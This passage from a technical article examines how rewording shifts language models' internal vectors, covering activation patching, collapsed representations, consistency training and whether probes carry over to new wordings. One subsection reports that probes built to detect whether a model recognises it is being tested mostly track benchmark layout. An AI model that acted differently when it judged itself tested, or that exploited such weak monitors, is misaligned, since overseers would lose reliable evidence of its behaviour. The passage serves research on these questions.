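Displacement and growth are both lengths, so they omit direction. To recover it, Hu and colleagues split the later displacement into a part along the earlier one and a part at right angles to it:

$$\delta_b = (1+q)\,\delta_a + r, \qquad r\perp\delta_a$$

The number $q$ gives the amount by which the layers between stretched or shrank the existing displacement, and $r$ is the new displacement that they added across it. With $\rho=\|r\|/\|\delta_a\|$, Pythagoras's theorem gives

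$$G^2 = (1+q)^2 + \rho^2$$

Suppose two rewordings both have $\delta_a=(3,0)$, but one ends with $\delta_b=(3,4)$ and the other with $\delta_b=(3,-4)$. Both have $q=0$, $\rho=4/3$ and a growth of 5/3. If the readout has $w=(0,1)$ and the original scores 2, the first rewording scores 6 and the second scores −2, so only the second changes the answer.

The general proof works the same way. Reversing $r$ leaves every length unchanged but reverses the sign of $w\cdot r$. Two shifts with the same lengths and growth can therefore affect the answer differently whenever $w$ has a component at right angles to $\delta_a$.

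In Qwen, most of the extra growth in failing rewordings between layers 52 and 54 was new displacement rather than stretching. Across 54 questions with both failing and successful rewordings, the squared growth was 0.44 higher for the failing ones, and $\rho^2$ was 0.38 higher. Between layers 54 and 56, $\rho^2$ was slightly lower for the failing ones, so the pattern doesn't hold in all late layers.

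Adding direction also improved the predictions on ReClor. In a new analysis fitted to that dataset, margin, displacement and growth together reached an AUROC of 0.974. Adding the gradient-based estimate of how much the shift at layer 54 reduced the margin raised the AUROC to 1.000, though this result again rests on only 14 failures. The estimate requires running the original question and knowing the correct answer. The improvement is not surprising, because layer 54 is so late in the network that the estimate is close to a direct calculation of the new margin.

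### Moving the vector back

Predictions alone can't show whether a displacement causes a failure. Researchers test this with activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as substituting part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. Hu and colleagues changed the last-token vector at layer 54 of Qwen to

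$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{reworded}} - h_{\text{original}})$$

and let the remaining layers run. At $\alpha=1$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha=0$ the original's vector replaces the rewording's. The table gives the results for 187 failures.

| Share of the displacement kept ($\alpha$) | Average gain in margin | Failures corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.11 | 17.6% |
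| 0.50 | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 0.25 | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 0 | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The effect also works in reverse. Lengthening the displacement by half made 9.6% of successful rewordings fail.

To test whether the direction of the edit mattered, they took 72 of the failures and compared a move halfway back towards the original with random moves of the same length. Moving towards the original corrected 51.4% of the failures, while random moves corrected 2.8%. Random moves at right angles to the direction of the original corrected 1.6%.

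This rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would have worked. But random moves are a weak comparison in such a large space, for the reason given earlier. The two kinds of edit also leave the vector at different distances from the original. Moving halfway back halves the distance, while a move of the same length at right angles increases it by about 12%. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of being closer to the original.

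A second experiment in Qwen did separate them. For each of 44 questions, Hu and colleagues took a failing and a successful rewording and swapped the direction of $r$ between them at layer 54, keeping $q$, $\rho$ and the length of the displacement the same. Using the successful rewording's direction corrected 33 of the 44 failures (75%). Random directions at the same angle from the old one corrected about 39%, perhaps because any turn moves $r$ away from the harmful direction. Using the failing rewording's direction made 34% of the successful rewordings fail, compared with about 1% for random directions. Distance can't explain these changes, since the swaps didn't alter it.

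The same swap on ReClor corrected five of seven failures and caused two of seven successful rewordings to fail. This agrees with the first result, but the sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect.

In Gemma, edits that reduced the distance more didn't correct more answers. Hu and colleagues edited the vector at layer 38, using correction directions borrowed from other questions and mirror images of those directions. The two edits in each pair had the same length and left the vector equally far from the original. When the borrowed direction came from a different kind of rewrite, the mirror image shortened the displacement at layer 45 by 2.2 on average, compared with 0.9 for the borrowed direction. But the mirror image corrected three failures in 96 trials, and the borrowed direction corrected five.

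### What the edits prove

These experiments show that the vector at layer 54 influences Qwen's answer and that the direction of its shift matters. They don't show that this vector accounts for the whole effect of rewording. Replacing it completely still left 19% of failures uncorrected, because the other tokens came from the reworded question.

Hu and colleagues measured this gap on ReClor by putting the reworded question's layer-54 vector into the original question's run. For each pair, they compared the resulting change in the margin with the change caused by rewording the whole question. The average absolute change from rewording was 1.15, and the two changes differed by 0.39. Replacing a single vector therefore doesn't reproduce a substantial part of the effect.

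Layer 54 does seem especially sensitive in Qwen. When every layer received a correction of the same length, the average gain in margin was 0.02 at layer 40, 0.27 at layer 52, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. The gain was smaller at layer 56 than at layer 54, so layer 54's advantage doesn't come only from later layers being easier to correct. But this test used failures from the same exam questions that Hu and colleagues had used to choose the layer, so it isn't independent confirmation.

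An edit can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains that changing a vector along one direction can activate a dormant pathway, while replacing the whole vector leaves the dormant part unchanged. Moving a vector halfway back, or swapping one part of it, may create a combination that no real prompt would produce.

Distance doesn't reveal this problem either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which edits worked through those pathways. The distance from the edited vector to its nearest natural neighbour identified these edits with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.62. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of using an unnatural route. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on one grammar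 task, but Liu and Chen had deliberately kept that method away from the model's usual route. The risk to Hu and colleagues' results may therefore be small, but nobody has measured it for their edits.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions with other components, and that these interactions scale with the distance between the old and new activations. The effect of a large correction is therefore harder to attribute to the edited vector alone than the effect of a small one.

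The effect of correcting a model's representations depends on which rewordings are included. Hu and colleagues restored only the attention component's output at the last token to its value for the original question. Across all rewordings of a set of ReClor questions, this shortened the later displacement by about 10% but did not clearly improve the margin. Some rewordings had made the correct answer more secure, and moving those back towards the original undid the benefit.

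After seeing this, they changed the target to failures only and committed to the new rule before testing it on 250 other ReClor questions. The edit corrected 13 of 27 failures, while random edits corrected none in 108 attempts. This is a fair test of the revised claim, but each kind of rewording had only 6 to 11 failing questions, fewer than the 20 they had set as the minimum for firm conclusions.

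Many failures depended on the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues showed the new questions in four orders, moving each option to a different letter. Of the 32 rewordings that failed in at least one order, 28 failed in exactly one and none failed in all four. Researchers who test only one order could therefore blame the wording for an error that disappears when the options move. Those who use multiple-choice questions should rotate the options for both the original and the rewording.

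The corrections were also specific to each question. Recomputing the edit for the current order corrected 16 of 37 failures. Edits borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter succeeded in 10 of 148 attempts, and random edits in none. So the correction probably doesn't work only by pushing the model towards a letter. But these results don't identify a fixed direction that restores any answer, because each correction was computed from the original version of the same question in the same order. A deployed model that receives only the reworded question doesn't have the original to compute the correction from.

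### The same digit, but different answers

Direction and margin may also explain cases where two phrasings seem to match inside the model but lead to different answers. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small language models to count how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, although a linear probe could recover the count from the model's vectors throughout the network.

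To see where the wrong number arose, Venkatesh applied the model's output layer to vectors from earlier layers and read off the most likely number. The table shows this number before and after layer 26 of 28 for five phrasings of the instruction, all of which have 10 as the correct answer.

| Phrasing | Entering layer 26 | Leaving layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Count the number of times…") | 10 | 14 | 14 |
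| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| List before instruction | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simplified | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The number decoded from the input to layer 26 was 10 for both the original and "how many" phrasings, but the final answers were 14 and 10, respectively. Someone who compared only the decoded numbers would have judged the two representations equivalent. The "tally" phrasing shows the opposite mismatch, since the decoded number was 8 but the final answer was still correct.

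The decoded number is the top-ranked option, but it doesn't show how far that option led the others. The feed-forward block in layer 26, which processes each token's vector separately, raised the score of 14 relative to that of 10 by 1.75 with the original phrasing and by 1.06 with "how many". If 10 had led 14 by 1.5 in both cases, the first shift would have put 14 ahead and the second would not. Venkatesh doesn't report the two leads, so this is only a possible explanation. The vectors may also have differed in other ways that affected later layers.

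The block does contribute to the error. When Venkatesh replaced its output with an average taken from lists of different words, the answer changed from 14 to 11. That is closer but still wrong, so other parts of the network must contribute too. The comparison used one prompt for each phrasing and didn't measure the distances between the vectors, so it can't show how often phrasings with the same decoded number get different answers, or whether their full vectors were close together.

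## Telling stable meaning from lost information

A model that turned every input into the same vector would look perfectly stable. The distance between the Alaska question and its paraphrase would be 0, but so would the distance between the Alaska question and a recipe for soup. Nothing computed from that vector could depend on the input, so every question would get the same answer.

Comparing rewordings with unrelated inputs detects this extreme case, because the baseline distance is also 0, but it doesn't detect a partial collapse. Suppose a vector encodes only the topic of a question. History questions lie far from chemistry questions, and paraphrases lie close together, so the normalised displacement is small. But the Alaska and Louisiana questions have the same vector, so no readout of that vector could answer both correctly.

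Answers can also be consistent because a model makes little use of part of its input. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models that answer yes/no questions about chest X-rays. On 2,499 questions about whether a finding was present, paraphrasing changed the answer for 9.4% of questions in MedGemma-27B and 18.2% in the smaller MedGemma-4B. But the larger model also kept its answer more often when a plain grey image replaced the X-ray, 85.0% of the time compared with 66.4% for the smaller model. Substituting another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller model's.

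Some of the larger model's consistency therefore probably comes from relying less on the image. Giving the same answer when a grey image replaces the X-ray isn't always a fault, since "no" may be correct for the X-ray and also a natural response to the grey image. The larger model also isn't always more consistent. Across all question types from the same hospital, it changed its answer on 10.6% of paraphrases, compared with 6.7% for the smaller model.

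### Unrelated images with matching vectors

The image pairs that Engstrom and colleagues built in 2019 are an early demonstration of excessive invariance. They started with two unrelated images, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$. Writing $R(x)$ for the vector in the network's next-to-last layer, they searched for the change $\delta$ to the source that minimises

$$\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

In an ordinary classifier, as noted earlier, a nearly invisible change to an image was enough to bring its vector close to that of a different image. A paraphrase test can't find such pairs, because it starts with inputs that have the same meaning and checks whether their vectors are close. Engstrom and colleagues instead made the vectors close and then checked whether the images were alike.

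They ran the same search on networks with adversarial training, which solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the error. For each training image, the method finds the change no larger than $\varepsilon$ that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image.

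In these networks, matching the target's vector produced an image that resembled the target, including when the target came from a class absent from the training data. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the image could change, they couldn't match the vector closely until the limit was much larger than $\varepsilon$.

Adversarial training penalises wrong labels for changed images, not distances between vectors, so a network that gave every image the same vector would have a large error. A penalty on distance alone would not stop a network from doing this, because the distance between identical vectors is zero.

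### Small edits that change the meaning

A one-word edit can reverse a text's meaning but barely move its vector. Most measurements of this come from text embedding models, which developers train to represent a whole text as one vector for search and comparison. These measurements don't directly show how a chat model's internal vectors behave.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that flags a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" still gave a similarity of 0.96. The check flagged none of the 56 changes of meaning, because even the least similar pair scored 0.83. Changing "must" to "should", or altering a quantity, was harder to detect than negation.

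Li, Michail and colleagues tested 29 embedding models in *Sentence Smith* (2025). Their program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element and turns the graph back into text. The table shows how often the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a paraphrase was.

| Edit | Altered sentence at least as close |
|---|---|
| Opposite word | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
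| Swapped roles, as in "The tiger bites the snake" for "The snake bites the tiger" | 21% |
| Missing detail | 10% |
| More general word, such as "animal" for "snake" | 9% |

Newer multilingual models detect negation more easily. In *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), negation was consistently the easiest of four edits to detect, ahead of swapped roles, opposites and more general words. But the test also changed, and the improvement may be due as much to its design as to the models. *ALEE* compares a translation with the original English sentence and an altered English one. Neither English sentence is likely to share many words with the translation, so shared words no longer favour the altered sentence. Accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, although each edit changed only one sentence.

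In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that 13 embedding models generally struggled with numerical details, such as whether a company's market share grew by 2% or 20%.

A representation that shifts only slightly may still encode the difference between two inputs. The two drug instructions have different vectors, and a probe that reads the right direction might separate such pairs reliably. A language model that answers "Russia" to the Alaska question and "France" to the Louisiana question must have kept the difference somewhere, even if the vector the researcher examined hardly changed. If the model gives the same answer to both versions and probes also fail to separate them, loss of information is a much better explanation for the small shift.

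### The ratio of rewordings to changes of meaning

A simple way to check for excessive invariance is to divide the average distance from an original to its rewordings by the average distance from the original to copies with a changed meaning:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{D_{\text{reworded}}}{D_{\text{changed}}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means that changing the meaning moves the vector more than rewording does. The table gives the ratio for four hypothetical models. The third model's vector mainly records the topic.

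| Model | Rewordings | Changed meanings | Unrelated inputs | Normalised displacement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Brittle | 10 | 8 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Partly collapsed | 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Fully collapsed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The good and partly collapsed models have the same normalised displacement, and only the ratio differs between them. But a ratio of 1 or more can occur either because representations move too far when the wording changes, as in the brittle model, or because they move too little when the meaning changes, as in the partly collapsed one. Researchers should therefore report the distances along with the ratio. In practice, rounding errors may give a fully collapsed model tiny distances and a ratio near 1.

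The ratio depends on the distance formula. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance squares the ratio if the vectors have equal length, so 0.25 becomes about 0.06. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with one sentence about grants. Adding two words that kept the sentence affirmative gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while adding "not" gave 0.98. The ratio is 2 with cosine distance and about 1.4 with Euclidean distance. The negation moved the vector less under both formulas, but it also added one word instead of two.

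**Matching the amount of rewording.** People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. This difference in the size of edits can distort a whole study. Frias measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts, and found about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

When Frias compared such reversals and restatements, similarity ranked every reversal above every faithful restatement in 13 of 18 combinations of model setup and task, an AUROC of 0. With word overlap held constant, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, and reversals moved the vector more than rewordings did in 29 of 36 comparisons. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 original texts and 80 pairs, but they show that the choice of edits alone can reverse the result.

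The Alaska question can illustrate Frias's design, in which every original has four altered copies:

| | Few words changed | Most words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Which nation sold Alaska to the United States? | From whom did Washington purchase Alaska? |
| Changed meaning | Which country sold Louisiana to the United States? | From whom did Washington purchase Louisiana? |

The researcher calculates the ratio separately for each column. Each kind of meaning change also needs its own ratio, since a model may respond strongly to negation but hardly at all to changed numbers.

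*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) makes the edits the same size by inserting either an article or "not" at a random place in a sentence. It measures the overlap between the two distributions of similarity scores, where 0 means complete separation and 1 means no separation. For one Dutch model, the overlap was 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of skills but 0.94 on English web text. But a random insertion often makes a sentence ungrammatical, so part of the effect may be a response to odd text.

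An average ratio can also hide questions that fail, so it helps to report triplet accuracy too, as *Sentence Smith* and *ALEE* both do. In a paraphrase test, this is the share of questions where the original is closer to its paraphrase than to the copy with a changed meaning. *Sentence Smith* counts ties as failures, so a model that gives every input the same vector would score 0.

### Training methods that align rewordings

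If distance is a good guide to robustness, training a model to treat rewordings alike should both shorten the distances and improve the answers. Three experiments only partly support this prediction.

Sun and colleagues, whose plot of familiar and new instructions appears earlier, kept the model's weights fixed and trained a few extra vectors placed in front of the prompt, using instructions that GPT-4 had paraphrased. Besides the usual error on the answer, they penalised the difference between the output probabilities for an instruction and its paraphrase. They didn't penalise the distance between internal vectors directly.

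The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, with distances to the nearest familiar instruction, as before.

| Tasks | Distance before | Distance after | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22.2 | 21.3 | 0.3 points |
| BIG-bench question answering | 22.4 | 23.0 | 0.4 points |
| BIG-bench yes/no classification | 30.1 | 27.9 | 4.2 points |
| BIG-bench classification with several categories | 26.0 | 24.6 | 0.3 points |

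The largest reduction in distance came with the largest gain in accuracy, which Sun and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But that pattern depends on the yes/no tasks, because in the other three groups accuracy rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points whether the distance fell by 1.4, fell by 0.9 or rose by 0.6.

The penalty itself seems to help. With new instructions on BIG-bench, accuracy rose by 1.8 points with the penalty and by 0.2 points without it. When Sun and colleagues instead trained all the model's weights with the penalty, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, so encouraging similar outputs doesn't always improve accuracy.

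**Training on artificial paraphrases.** Fu and Barez took a different approach after finding their 0.36 correlation between distance and lost quality. Their method adds a displacement $\delta$ to the model's vectors at one layer, as a stand-in for a paraphrase. It alternates between two steps:

1. With the model fixed, find the longest $\delta$ that keeps $|J_\delta-J_0|\le\epsilon$. Here $J_0$ is the model's error on the reference answer without the displacement, $J_\delta$ is the error with it, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted change.
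2. With $\delta$ fixed, train the model to reduce $J_\delta$.

The method therefore teaches the later layers to tolerate a long displacement. It has no term that makes real paraphrases lie closer together.

Fu and Barez measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to one from GPT-4, taking the worst result among the versions of each request. This worst-case win rate was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, rising from 1.4% to 2.0% in Llama-3-8b, from almost 0 to 1.6% in Mistral-7b and from almost 0 to 4.0% in Llama-2-13b. These gains are small, and the largest comes from only 40 requests.

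A competing method that aligns output probabilities did better on Llama-3-8b, with 3.1%. Fu and Barez also report a worst-case rate for their own method on this model of 2.0% in the main results but 5.0% in a separate test of the method's components. That gap is several times the method's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, so the evidence for an improvement in this model is weak.

**Training on the majority answer.** The third experiment includes a check for collapse. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) gives the model each question in 4 to 15 formats and, without needing the correct answer, trains it to give its most common answer in all of them. A second penalty applies to formats where the model gives a different answer or is less confident, and pulls their output probabilities towards those of the formats where it confidently gives the majority answer.

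Across 11 datasets, agreement between formats in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose by 11.6 points on average. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, rose by 8.9 points. Cosine similarity between the final-layer vectors for different formats of the same question rose on 10 of the 11 datasets, and the average increase was 0.040.

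Hejabi and colleagues checked whether different answers remained distinct by averaging each example's vectors over its formats and grouping the examples by correct answer. The table shows cosine distances for RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Average cosine distance on RTE | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Between formats of the same example | 0.053 | 0.012 |
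| From an example to the centre of its answer class | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Between the centres of the two classes | 0.028 | 0.032 |

The classes moved slightly apart, whereas all three distances would have shrunk if everything had moved towards one point. The distance between formats divided by the distance between classes, which is a rough version of the ratio test, fell from 1.9 to 0.4. The change in this ratio is more informative than its size, because averaging makes the distance between classes smaller than a typical distance between examples. Classes also became tighter in three other datasets of the same kind, but the distance between classes rose by only about 0.001.

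This check covers only distinctions between answer classes. If every RTE example with the answer "yes" received the same vector, the distance within that class would fall to 0. This would count as an improvement under the check, even though the model would have lost everything else about those examples. Results on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a blank refers to, offer some evidence against such merging. The average distance from an example to its class centre rose from 0.037 to 0.077, while representations of the same example in different formats became much more similar.

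More consistent answers weren't always better. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, agreement rose from 85% to 87% while the F1 score fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Such a low F1 score suggests that the model rarely answered "yes" when it should have, and a model that answers "no" to almost every question will be consistent even when it is wrong.

Aligning outputs can therefore improve robustness, but shorter distances aren't necessary for the improvement, as in Irpan and colleagues' response-based training.

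### When distance becomes a training target

A short distance between original and reworded inputs is weaker evidence of robustness if the model was trained to produce it. Training can shorten the distance by representing meaning better, but also by discarding details, shrinking every vector, or moving the effect of wording to a layer where training doesn't penalize distance.

Training on distance can make a short distance much weaker evidence of robustness. Suppose half of all models are robust. Without training on distance, 80% of robust models and 20% of fragile ones have short distances, so a model with a short distance has an 80% chance of being robust. If training on distance raises these shares to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to $0.95/(0.95+0.90)$, or about 51%.

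The same problem can arise when the penalty applies to outputs. Hejabi and colleagues measured similarity using the final-layer vector just before the answer, and training the model to produce similar output probabilities strongly influences that vector. Distances at earlier layers would be more independent evidence, although training can affect them too.

Training a model to push apart the vectors of a sentence and an altered version with a different meaning prevents the simplest kind of collapse. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four embedding models. The training moved altered sentences further from the originals when the change was a negation or a different spatial relation, but less clearly when it changed which word modifies which. Search quality on other datasets fell by 8–9% in three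 models and by 40% in the fourth. This drop may depend on the method, since *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports better handling of negation with comparable performance on general tests.

Once the training includes both kinds of pair, the ratio has become a target as well. Several tests can still provide separate evidence:

- **New changes of meaning.** If training used negations, the researcher tests swapped roles and numbers, and checks that the answers change correctly as well as the vectors.
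- **Missing information.** The researcher removes what the answer depends on, as in "Which country sold it to the United States?" A model that still answers "Russia" without asking what "it" means may be relying on habit.
- **Correctness on unused formats.** Hejabi and colleagues kept five formats of each of four datasets out of training. Training on more of the other formats generally improved both F1 and agreement on these five.
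- **Details the training didn't label.** A new probe can test whether the vectors still distinguish Alaska from Louisiana, even if both questions belonged to the same class during training.
- **Close neighbours with different meanings.** The researcher searches a large pool of questions for pairs with nearly matching vectors and reads them, much as Engstrom and colleagues looked at the images behind matching vectors.

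## Testing whether the features carry over to new wordings

A model can keep different meanings apart and still encode a property, such as whether a statement is true, differently in familiar and unfamiliar phrasings. The distance between an original and its rewording can't show whether this has happened. Their vectors may be close only because the texts share a topic, a length or most of their words, or far apart even though the part that encodes truth hasn't changed.

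### Short moves that break a feature

Suppose a model represents each statement as a vector of two numbers. The first is 20 for statements about Alaska and −20 for statements about plants. The second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Statements on different topics are about 40 apart, and a probe trained to detect truth would use only the second number. The table shows three ways rewording might change all the vectors.

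| Effect of rewording | Distance moved | AUROC of the original probe | AUROC of a new probe trained on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the second number to 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverses the sign of the second number | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Adds 30 to the first number | 30 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two cases, the vectors move by at most 5% of the baseline distance, and a plot would show every rewording in its own topic's cluster. Yet the first change erases the difference between true and false, and the second makes the original probe rank every false statement above every true one. In the third case, the vectors move by three quarters of the baseline distance, but the probe still works perfectly.

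AUROC depends only on the order of the probe's scores, so it can stay high even when rewording moves scores across the probe's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, true statements score between 1 and 2, false ones score between −2 and −1, and rewording lowers every score by 3. True statements still rank above false ones, so AUROC stays at 1, but the probe now labels every statement false. Researchers who plan to use a probe with a fixed threshold should report its accuracy too.

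### Two probes for two questions

A probe trained on the originals and applied to rewordings tests whether the same direction still works. A probe trained afresh on rewordings tests whether the information is still there. Researchers can run both tests together:

1. Split the questions into two groups, keeping all versions of a question together.
2. Train one probe on the originals in the first group and another on their rewordings.
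3. Apply both probes to the rewordings in the second group.
4. Apply the original probe to the originals in the second group.

The last step measures how well the original probe handles new questions in familiar wording. Without it, a drop in performance on reworded questions could come from the new questions rather than the new wording.

| Original probe on rewordings | New probe on rewordings | What the results suggest |
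|---|---|---|
| High | High | The same direction works for both wordings |
| Low | High | The information remains, but the original direction depended on the wording |
| Low | Low | This kind of probe can't find the information at this layer and token |
| High | Low | The new probe probably had too few rewordings to learn from |

Two low scores don't prove that the model has lost the information. It may be at another layer or token, or in a form too complex for the probe.

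A probe can also succeed because certain words happen to go with one label. To measure this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on short word sequences from the text, without using the language model. It applies this check to Marks and Tegmark's 2023 truth probes. In models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes trained on number comparisons reached an accuracy of 0.97 on Spanish–English translations. The text-only classifier scored 0.49, so shared wording can't explain the probes' success.

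The move from "larger than" statements to "smaller than" statements was harder. The text-only classifier scored 0.00, presumably because the number patterns that signal truth in one set signal falsehood in the other. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, and the one for the larger model scored 0.55. The smaller model's probe therefore depended on the wording almost as much as the text-only classifier did.

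A probe's advantage over a text-only classifier can vary between test sets. Tsatsos (2026) tested probes that detect harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. On a set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On another set, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

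### When the direction fails but the information remains

Several groups have used probes to detect whether a language model can tell a test from ordinary use. They usually train the probe on benchmark questions and real chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by having a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts each probe labelled as a test, using vectors from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

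| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test items in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark question. Making chat messages more formal without changing their layout barely affected it. The second probe worked on both formats. This is a stricter test than training on the rewritten prompts alone, because a single direction has to work for both formats. But all the conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

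Truth probes can fail in the same way at only some layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, as in the second row of the numerical example. Probes trained on the negated statements did almost perfectly from the early to middle layers, so the information was available. The original probes also worked well on negated statements in the middle layers.

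Poulis and colleagues explain the early failure by splitting the truth signal into two directions. A general direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence is negated. A second direction reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. The two were roughly equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A short distance between rewordings at layer 7 would therefore be poor evidence of a general truth feature, even though a probe at that layer could score almost perfectly on ordinary statements.

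Researchers sometimes measure the angle between directions fitted to different wordings instead of running a transfer test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, fitted directions separating tests from ordinary use in ten models. Each direction came from one of 36 pairs of framings placed around identical task texts. Two directions fitted with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different pairs of framings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A single task was enough to recover the direction for a given pair almost exactly, so this problem can be fixed by adding framings but not by adding tasks.

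The angle alone doesn't determine how well a probe transfers. If two classes have average vectors that lie $d$ standard deviations apart, and the vectors vary equally in every direction, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the best direction has

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the best direction scores 0.95, one at 35° from it scores 0.91 and one at 68° scores 0.73. Real vectors don't vary equally in every direction, so the result can be better or worse. Tsatsos found rotations of 17° to 35° between a model and its successors, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the set with alarming words. Those rotations came from further training, not rewording, but they show why the transfer test is more informative than the angle.

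### Retraining truth probes on altered text

Haller and colleagues ran the new-probe test on a large scale, with more than 2,000 probes. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and measured truthfulness in three ways:

- A linear probe reads the last token's vector.
- A non-linear probe, which is a small neural network with three hidden layers, reads the same vector.
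- P(True) shows the model six examples, asks it whether a statement is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

Haller and colleagues took statements from True-False, a collection of simple factual claims. They made others by joining questions from three question sets, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, to right or wrong answers. They altered the statements with character errors, extra punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. They also reordered clauses to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*. For each kind of change, they trained and tested the two probes on text altered in that way.

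They then plotted AUROC against average perplexity, their measure of how unfamiliar the wording was, and fitted a straight line. On the original True-False statements, all three methods scored at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the non-linear probe, −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). Across the four datasets, the non-linear probe's slopes ranged from −0.43 to −1.76 for this model and varied much more for other models.

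| Slope for the non-linear probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | −0.43 | −1.53 | −0.07 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.46 | −2.22 | −0.10 |
| OpenBookQA | −0.77 | −1.77 | −0.05 |
| MMLU | −1.76 | −5.30 | 0.29 |

These slopes are hard to interpret. With a single predictor, an ordinary standardised slope equals the correlation, so it can't go below −1. Haller and colleagues report a slope of −1.76, so they must have scaled the variables in some other way, and the slope can't be converted directly into a loss of AUROC.

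A flat slope also doesn't prove robustness. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements, so it had little room to fall. The linear probe for Gemma 3 4B may have the same problem. Its slope was 0.00 on all four datasets with no measurable uncertainty, which is exactly the result a probe would give if it guessed on every version.

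AUROC also fell on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, so the decline wasn't limited to facts the model didn't know. It started higher on these questions than on the full set but fell at about the same rate. However, the model had answered the unaltered questions, so this comparison doesn't show whether it would also have answered the altered versions correctly.

### Other explanations for the decline

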